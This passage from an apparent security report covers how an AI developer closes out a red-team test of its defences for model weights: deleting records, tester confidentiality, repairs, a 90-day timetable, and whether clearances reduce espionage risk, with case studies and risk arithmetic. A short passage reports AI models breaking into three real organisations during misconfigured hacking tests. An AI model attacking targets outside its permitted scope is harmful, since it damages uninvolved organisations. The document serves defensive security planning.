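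It makes sense to set a different deletion date for each kind of record. Nobody needs the captured passwords once the developer has replaced them, so they can be deleted then, along with the chat messages and most copied files. The developer should keep exploits and detailed logs until the retest. It could keep the report and the record of repairs for three years, along with one sealed copy of the logs in case of a lawsuit. The developer's lawyers must be able to stop any deletion, because a company that expects a lawsuit is not allowed to destroy relevant evidence.

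### Storage at the firm or at the developer

A red-team firm has good reasons to want its own copy of the test records. It can use them to defend itself if the developer blames it for an outage or a leak, and its insurer may insist on seeing them. A copy held outside the developer also makes it harder for an executive to remove an embarrassing finding. But a firm with several AI clients becomes a better target with each report it keeps.

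If only the developer stores the records, there are fewer copies to protect. But an intruder at the company might then find the report describing the company's weaknesses. NIST recommends encrypting test data and isolating it from the everyday network. For a developer, that could mean an offline machine in a locked room, with a log of everyone who opens the files.

The developer's systems are the better choice if the contract deals with the firm's worries. The firm can keep the hash of the final report, which reveals nothing about the contents but would show whether anyone had altered the developer's copy. The contract can also let the firm's lawyers read the logs on the developer's premises in a dispute. The firm would still hold its invoices, timesheets and contract, which reveal little if they use the code name.

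### What the testers remember

The developer cannot erase what testers remember, so it depends partly on promises of confidentiality. The European Central Bank's sample contract keeps the confidentiality terms in force after the relationship ends, and under the bank's guidance, a firm should not use what it learned in a test to serve other clients. Everyone who worked on the test, including subcontractors' staff, signs these terms.

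These terms have to separate the developer's secrets from the tester's professional knowledge. A tester may tell his next client that a certain make of badge reader is easy to fool, but not that this developer has one on its loading dock. The terms must also leave him free to report suspected crimes. US trade-secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer for that purpose.

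A developer might also want to forbid testers to work for its rivals, but California law makes this difficult. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most contracts that stop a person from practising a lawful profession, and since 2024 the state has treated such terms as unenforceable even if the person signed them elsewhere. A one-year ban on working for rival AI developers might suit the SenL-3 testers in a state that allows it, but it would probably be unenforceable against an individual in California. A confidentiality agreement can also be unenforceable if it is so broad that the tester could not work in his field without breaking it.

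Agreements between companies can restrict more, because California's courts generally accept them if they are reasonable. The firm could probably promise not to assign the same testers to one of the developer's rivals for a year, but that promise would not cover a tester who resigns. The developer can make resignation less likely by booking the three testers who know the full route to do the retest and paying the firm a retainer for their time.

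A ban on working for rivals would do little against espionage, because a tester willing to sell the route to a foreign state has already decided to break a more serious law.

The developer benefits more from hearing that a stranger has approached a former tester before a sale than after it. Most testers have no general legal duty to tell a former client that a stranger has offered them money, so the contract should require this for perhaps three years. It should also name a person for testers to call, and that person should call the three testers who know the full route once or twice a year. The call may also reveal what the stranger asked about, such as a particular building, so that the developer knows where to look first.

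Testers can make these approaches less likely by not publicizing their work. A recruiter can identify a tester from an online profile that mentions breaking into a leading AI laboratory. The contract should forbid such mentions, and the firm should not name the developer in its advertising.

### Repairing what is easy to remember

Fixing flaws quickly protects the developer even if a tester breaks every promise, because a description of a fixed flaw is of little use to an attacker. NIST advises testers to report critical flaws as soon as they find them, so some repairs can begin before the test ends.

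Security teams usually repair the most severe flaws first. After a red-team test, they should also consider how easily a tester could remember and describe each flaw. A tester is unlikely to memorise a 40-character key but could easily remember that the camera over the loading dock does not cover the left-hand door. Moving the camera may take an hour and would make that knowledge out of date.

It also helps to fix the cause of a flaw, not just the instance the tester found. NIST traces many flaws to a few root causes, such as slow updates or poor training. If a tester got in through a server that had missed an update and the company patches only that server, he still knows that the company updates slowly and could guess that another server has the same problem. Fixes can also be reversed. NIST notes that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for a test and restore the old ones afterwards,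 which would make a tester's old knowledge correct again.

Some findings stay valuable because they describe things the developer cannot quickly change. Walls, cable routes and server room locations may stay the same for as long as the company uses the building, so a tester who learns that a wall lets radio signals escape may have useful information for a decade. The basic design of the network and the security features of the company's AI chips also change slowly. The first draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on measures such as construction and hardware because they need years of planning.

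The developer can put other defences around a weakness of this kind, such as a guard, an alarm or a second locked door. It should tell as few testers as possible about them, so that the testers' knowledge goes out of date. The next red team may need to know about some of these defences, which is another reason to choose its members carefully.

### A closing timetable for the team of twelve

The developer in the fictional example gives itself 90 days. Each task has an owner, and someone else checks it. A real timetable would give people's names as well as their job titles, because often no one takes responsibility for a task assigned to a whole department.

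| Day | Task | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disable the testers' accounts and passes, and change the most powerful passwords | Head of the inside group | An engineer tries every account and pass |
| 1–4 | Remove implants and planted devices | The inside group's engineer, using the deputy's list | A second engineer compares the list with the logs |
| 5–10 | Replace every exposed secret | Developer's head of IT | The second engineer tries the old passwords and tokens |
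| 10 | Return equipment, except the report writer's laptop | Test lead | The inside group compares it with the list of what it issued |
| 11–21 | Finish the report and transfer the evidence | Report writer | Both sides compare hashes, and the developer takes back the last laptop |
| 22–28 | Wipe the firm's devices and delete its other copies | Firm's IT administrator | The developer's engineer watches and matches serial numbers |
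| 29–30 | Sign the certificate | Firm's managing director | The developer's lawyer compares it with the engineer's notes |
| 29–35 | Interview all twelve testers | Developer's head of security | A second interviewer follows up anything they admit |
| 1–75 | Repair the flaws | Developer's head of security | Someone who did not make the repair tests it |
| 76–85 | Retest the repairs | Test lead | The inside group compares the results with the original log |
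| 86–90 | Close the retest accounts, confirm that old backups have expired, and set dates for deleting the rest | Head of the inside group | The second approver from the board reviews the file |

Each interview takes about twenty minutes. The interviewer asks specific questions, such as whether the tester ever emailed himself a note, used an AI tool through a personal account or took a photograph. People are more likely to admit small lapses if the only consequence is having to delete the material, so the developer should say at the start that no one will lose future work over an honest mistake.

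The 90 days allow time for backups to expire. If the firm keeps its backups for 60 days, a file deleted on day 28 will disappear from them by day 88. If the firm keeps backups for a year, it has to delete the relevant ones by hand, or the developer has to leave the matter open until they expire.

During the retest, a few testers need accounts again, and they read the old logs on the developer's premises. They may also install new implants and capture new passwords, so the developer has to repeat the first steps on a smaller scale after day 85.

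Repairs are the most likely step to run late, since redesigning a network can easily take more than 75 days. On day 90, the second approver should therefore receive a list of every remaining flaw, with the person responsible for fixing it and a due date. At least three people outside the company know how to exploit these unfixed flaws.

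## Whether cleared status lowers the risk

Suppose a developer must choose between two equally skilled candidates for test lead. One holds a current Top Secret clearance through work for another client. The other has never held a clearance but has passed every check a private company can run. Most developers would pick the cleared candidate because the government has searched records they can't see. But she is the safer choice only if those searches catch people who would sell the route to the model's weights, and if she hasn't changed since.

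### The case for the cleared candidate

Government vetting does stop some spies before they see a secret. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre on personnel security. One of them, Glenn Shriver, took money from Chinese intelligence officers who wanted him to get a job at the State Department or the CIA. He lied on his applications, and the authorities caught him before he had access to any secrets. A private company checking his degree and court records would probably have found nothing wrong. Other people like him may never apply because they expect to fail, though nobody can count them.

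Officials also keep checking people after clearing them. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led investigators to look into his travel and finances. The FBI arrested him in November 1996. The government now runs continuous checks on about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors, according to DCSA (2025).

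Known betrayals by cleared people are rare. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for classified information and 2,949,756 of them had access to it, according to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). In Herbig's study, 37 people who began offending between 1990 and 2015 held a clearance when they started, or about 1.4 a year. Relative to the number of people eligible in 2019, that is roughly one known offender a year for every three million, or one in 100,000 over a thirty-year career.

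This estimate is rough, because the cleared population changed over those years and the count leaves out undetected offenders. But even if investigators missed nine offenders out of ten, only one cleared person in 10,000 would have turned. The bigger problem is that most cleared people know nothing a foreign state would pay much for. Someone who can describe how to reach a frontier model's weights is a far more attractive target than the average holder of a Secret clearance, so her risk of turning is probably well above average.

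### When spies turned

Most of the 209 people committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. Of the 186 in this group, 134 (nearly three-quarters) already held a clearance when they began spying. Another ten used access from a clearance they had given up or lost, and 20 worked through a cleared accomplice.

Some of the 134 may already have been disloyal when officials approved them. Herbig's figures record when someone began to spy, which may be long after they first intended to. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union while he was waiting for his clearance, and planned to start stealing documents as soon as it came through. The study's tables don't separate spies who formed the intention before approval from those who formed it afterward, so nobody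 can calculate from them how many a perfect investigation would have stopped.

Some spies were already working for a foreign service when the US government vetted them. A fellow student recruited Ana Montes for Cuba, and the two travelled there for training in March 1985. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading Cuba analyst and was still spying when the FBI arrested her in 2001. Kendall Myers and his wife began working for Cuba in 1978. He obtained a State Department job with a clearance in 1985, after Cuba instructed him to find that kind of work, and kept it until 2007. Vetting missed Montes for about 16 years and Myers for about 22, even though it should be best at catching people who are hostile from the start.

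Others seem to have begun offending in middle age, long after their initial approval. Just over half of those who began after 1990 were at least 40 at the time. Herbig also collected reports of trouble in the six months before each person started. Of the 209 people, 68 were struggling with debt, 20 had marital problems and 20 had begun an affair. In 16 cases a sudden financial crisis seems to have been the final trigger. These numbers come mostly from press reports and court papers, so the true numbers are probably higher. The figures support checking a tester's finances again just before the work begins. However, two-thirds of the offenders had no reported debt problem, and many honest people struggle with debt.

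Self-reporting is a weak defence against changes of this kind. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US military's Pacific headquarters with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student in 2011 and gave her secret information about nuclear plans and missile defence. The rules required him to disclose foreign contacts, but he changed her name on the form to a man's.

A lapsed clearance is even weaker evidence. Ten people in the study had no current clearance and relied on what they remembered, as a former tester would. Robert Hoffman retired from the US Navy in 2011 after 20 years in which he learned how submarines track and avoid one another. The following year he wrote down some of those secrets from memory and left them in a hollow tree for people from the FBI whom he took to be Russian agents. The FBI had noticed him because he posted online about a holiday in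 Belarus. His record at retirement would have looked excellent to a red-team firm.

Recruiters also seek out cleared experts, but Herbig's figures suggest that recruitment accounts for a minority of known cases. Of the 66 people since 1990 whose entry into espionage she could classify, 39 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11. Recruited spies are probably a larger share of undetected spies, because professional recruiters take care to avoid notice, while volunteers often walk into embassies that the FBI is watching.

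Of the people who began spying before 1980, 37 percent kept going for at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who began after 1990. Herbig calls this decline heartening, but part of it may be due to the study ending in 2015. Someone who started in 2008 and escaped notice until 2020 could not be included, so recent spying careers look shorter than they are.

### Why nobody has measured the difference

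Herbig's data do not settle whether cleared people pose less risk than uncleared people. Among all 209 offenders, the share without a clearance rose from 18 percent in the first group to 43 percent in the last. This does not necessarily mean that cleared people were becoming safer, because prosecutors had begun to bring more cases for offences that require no secrets, such as illegal exports or acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and Herbig included them.

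Classic espionage cases are also weak evidence against clearances. In those cases, 88 percent of the spies had access to classified information, but people without access have little to sell, so most spies would have access even if vetting lowered the risk.

The two groups also differ in how likely they are to be caught. The FBI looks for spies among cleared people, and their agencies log what they read. A private company whose engineer sells a design may never notice, or may prefer to keep quiet. People who apply for cleared jobs also already differ from everyone else. Those with serious criminal records mostly don't apply, while former intelligence operators know more than most people about hiding what they do.

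A fair test would randomly assign people to be vetted or not, give both groups the same access to the same secrets, and count the thefts. No agency would agree to this. If one unvetted person in 10,000 stole secrets and vetting halved that rate, the test would also need nearly half a million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Comparing people who barely passed vetting with people who barely failed doesn't work either, because those who failed never get access to the secrets.

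### How well the government checks

Without such a test, a developer can at least ask whether the government carries out its checks properly, but the public figures are poor. ODNI reported 964,138 clearance approvals in the 2019 fiscal year, a total that mixes new clearances with renewals. The report also charts how often intelligence agencies denied or revoked clearances, but censors blacked out the percentages. Even uncensored, these would be hard to interpret, because a high refusal rate could mean that officials had stopped many dangerous people or that they had turned away many honest people with debts.

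GAO found mistakes in the 2024 processing times. It also judged that 42 percent of seven agencies' data on clearance decisions for one quarter of that year was inaccurate or incomplete, as was 86 percent of their data on continuous vetting. These are errors in the reporting, not necessarily in the decisions themselves, but they make it hard for the government to tell how well its vetting system works.

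The Performance Accountability Council says continuous vetting keeps producing alerts containing information new to officials, which it separates from alerts about matters someone had already reported. But someone has to investigate the alerts, and the number awaiting further enquiry rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. If the cleared candidate's name is in that queue, she may finish the test before anyone reads her file.

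The checks can also be incomplete from the start. A private company, US Investigations Services (USIS), used to do much of the fieldwork. In 2014 the Justice Department accused it of sending the government at least 665,000 background investigations between 2008 and 2012, about 40 percent of its cases in that period, without the quality review its contract required. Staff allegedly called the practice "dumping" and used it to meet revenue targets. The company's parent settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments, without a court ruling on the claims. The allegation concerned the final review, and most of those investigations may have been sound. But a developer looking at a clearance from those years cannot tell whether anyone at the company reviewed the file before sending it.

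### What a passed polygraph is worth

Former operators have often passed an agency polygraph, and a developer might count that in their favour. In 2003 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a table that helps to judge how much weight a pass deserves. The table covers a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph. The committee assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in practice and calculated results for two settings, one that catches most spies and one that clears most honest employees.

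| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest people who fail | Honest people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the strict setting, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies, so about 199 of every 200 failures are false alarms. An agency that dismissed everyone who failed would lose a sixth of its staff. If it screened twelve honest red-team testers this way, it should expect to reject about two. The lenient setting rejects far fewer honest people but misses eight out of ten spies.

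In the table, one person in 1,000 is a spy before the test. Among those who pass, the figure falls to about one in 4,200 at the strict setting, but only to about one in 1,245 at the lenient setting. A developer doesn't know which setting an agency used or how it treated doubtful results, so it should give a pass little weight. Hostile services also prepare their agents for the test. Montes, for example, practised polygraphs during her training in Cuba.

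The same arithmetic applies to any check for something rare. Background investigators who reject everyone with a warning sign will mostly reject honest people, because honest people far outnumber spies. A warning sign therefore justifies asking a tester more questions or giving her a role with access to less information, but it doesn't show that she is a spy.

### What vetting could have caught

Individual cases show which warning signs were available beforehand and who could have acted on them. They can't prove a general rule, because people remember the failures and never hear about would-be spies who didn't apply.

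Harold Martin worked for a series of contractors that served the NSA, and took secret files home for about twenty years. In 2016 the FBI found an estimated 50 terabytes of data in his house, shed and car. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of it to anyone. *The New York Times* reported in 2016 that he had kept his clearance despite a drunk-driving arrest, unpaid taxes and a charge of computer harassment. A private company could have found most of this in court records. The government could have found it too, so the weakness was probably in how officials judged the record. However, none of these things suggests that a person hoards secrets, and searching his bag as he left work would have helped more than another interview.

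Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of the suspension. He still received a Top Secret clearance. Later, his supervisors caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but he went on working with the same systems. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of his unit had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

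In this case colleagues saw the danger but didn't report it through formal channels. That reluctance is common. Herbig cites a 1994 poll in which half of the Americans surveyed said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first try talking to the person. In later research, people said they would report something if it clearly concerned security. A red-team firm should therefore ask its testers to report specific acts, such as keeping a client's files at home, rather than vague signs such as drinking or a bad mood.

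Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013, two years after USIS had reinvestigated him. According to a government review described by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2013, the investigators did not verify his account of an earlier security violation at the CIA or look properly into a trip to India. They also learned little about him from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend. A more careful investigation might have delayed his clearance. Or it might have found only a minor problem in his record and strong opinions about surveillance, which are not reasons to refuse a clearance. Herbig discusses his case but leaves him out of her figures because no court has tried him.

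Peter Williams is the closest match to a private red-teamer. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools, and rose to general manager. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight components of those tools and sold them to a Russian broker that says it resells such tools to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

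A judge sentenced Williams in February 2026 to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and a house, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reported that he admitted the thefts had cost his employer an estimated $35 million.

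The Australian agency vets its staff thoroughly, so Williams must once have passed a demanding investigation. He has since said that he was suffering from depression, burnout and money problems when he decided to steal, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He had a reason to make himself sound desperate before sentencing, but if his account is true, these problems developed after he left government. A new credit check might have found the money problems. A colleague might have noticed the depression and burnout, but few employees report the mental health of the person who runs their company. Prosecutors said that Williams also oversaw the company's inquiry into the leak. A developer should insist that suspicions about a test go to someone outside the firm's management.

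The ransomware case involved people who may never have held a clearance. Ryan Goldberg managed responses to cyberattacks for the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin (no relation to Harold) negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint. In 2023 they used BlackCat, a criminal group's ransomware, to attack American companies. A medical device company in Florida paid them about $1.2 million. Both men pleaded guilty in December 2025. Goldberg had told the FBI he wanted to get out of debt.

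A credit check would have had a fair chance of finding that debt. But thousands of other security specialists owe money, and both men would have scored near the top on a skills test. The case supports access limits more than clearances, because Goldberg and Martin learned how companies defend themselves, and how much they pay, from what their clients had to show them.

Martin, Teixeira, Snowden and Williams had all passed government vetting, and all four could copy secrets without another person's approval. Requiring a second person to approve every copy, or using computers that block external drives, would have hindered each of them whatever his motive. The same controls protect a developer's files but not what a tester remembers, so vetting matters more for the three people who know the full route than for someone who handles files under supervision.

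### Losses without a disloyal insider

A developer can also lose control of its most sensitive systems even when everyone involved is loyal. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. The group used access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, and got in on the day of the model's limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models. No public evidence links the group to a foreign government. Clearing the contractor's staff might have made them more careful, but limiting access to approved devices would have been a more direct remedy.

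The essay lists two other Anthropic lapses from the month before. A faulty setting revealed information about the same model before its planned announcement, and a separate mistake exposed the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Investigators checking for foreign contacts and debts would not have found either risk.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The tests involved Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' hacking skills. The same wrong setting would have led to the same break-ins even if every engineer on those tests had held a Top Secret clearance. A red team that attacks a developer's live network could make a similar mistake, such as using a captured password to enter a supplier's systems. A second engineer who checks the list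 of permitted targets every morning would protect against that mistake better than any background check.

A state may also not need to recruit a tester. The essay puts the security of frontier AI companies at about RAND's Security Level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a well-resourced state. If that is right, a foreign service could break in over the internet, and vetting the red team would hinder it only slightly. Vetting should become more valuable as the developer fixes the flaws that the testers find, because recruiting a person then becomes one of the easier ways in.

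### The odds for a team of twelve

To compare vetting with the reorganisation of the fictional team, the developer can assume that each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, independently of the others. This figure is a guess. It is far higher than the rate of known betrayal among cleared people, which seems reasonable for people with such valuable knowledge.

Each tester has a 0.999 chance of being honest. The chance that all twelve are honest is 0.999¹², or about 98.8 percent, so the chance that at least one is hostile is about 1.2 percent. For *n* testers who each have a chance *p* of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile tester is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the chance that at least one person who knows the full route is hostile.

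| Risk for each tester | All twelve know the full route | Only three know it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 1 in 2,000, if vetting halves the risk | 0.6 percent | 0.15 percent |

Limiting the full route to three people cuts the risk to a quarter. To do as well, vetting would have to remove three-quarters of each person's risk, and there is no good evidence that it removes even half. The developer can do both, but if it has time for only one before the test begins, it should reorganise the team.

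The 0.3 percent figure excludes the other nine testers, each of whom still knows something worth selling. It also excludes the possibility that a spy works out the full route by combining what an entry tester, a network tester and a final-stage tester know. If the testers were independent, the chance of a hostile person in each of the three pairs would be about 1 in 125 million. That number is not credible, because a tester recruited by a foreign service can tell it who else is on the team, who is unhappy and who needs money. This makes the second recruitment much more likely than the first.

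Testers also share an employer. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that the firm's owners are working for a foreign state and can get the full route from anyone who knows it. The risk for the original team then rises from 1.2 to about 1.7 percent, and for the reorganised team from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent, so the reorganisation cuts the risk by only about half. Vetting individual testers does little to reduce the remaining risk, so the developer would gain more by investigating the owners.

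Targeted recruitment changes the numbers most. An intelligence service that wants the weights will try to find out who knows the full route and approach those people, rather than wait for one of the twelve to turn out hostile by chance. If each of them has a 5 percent chance of accepting an offer, a service that approaches all three has a 14 percent chance of success. In the original team it could approach all twelve, and its chance would be 46 percent. If vetting halved each person's chance of accepting, the figures would fall to about 7 and 26 percent. Both precautions still help, but a skilled recruiter will begin with the person most likely to accept, and the risks are already dozens of times higher than those in the table.

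Each approach also puts the recruiter at risk. If half of those who refuse tell the developer, a service that approaches all three has about an 86 percent chance of being reported by at least one of them. The developer can then warn the others and change the defences they know about. Making testers more likely to report an offer may therefore be more useful than another round of record checks.

Of the two candidates for test lead, the cleared one is probably the lower risk, because officials have searched files that the developer can't, and because she has a formal duty to report a suspicious approach. But she is easier for a recruiter to find, especially if she advertises her clearance online. If the two are otherwise equal, the developer should choose her, keep her role secret, and check her recent finances and outside work as thoroughly as it would have checked the other candidate's.
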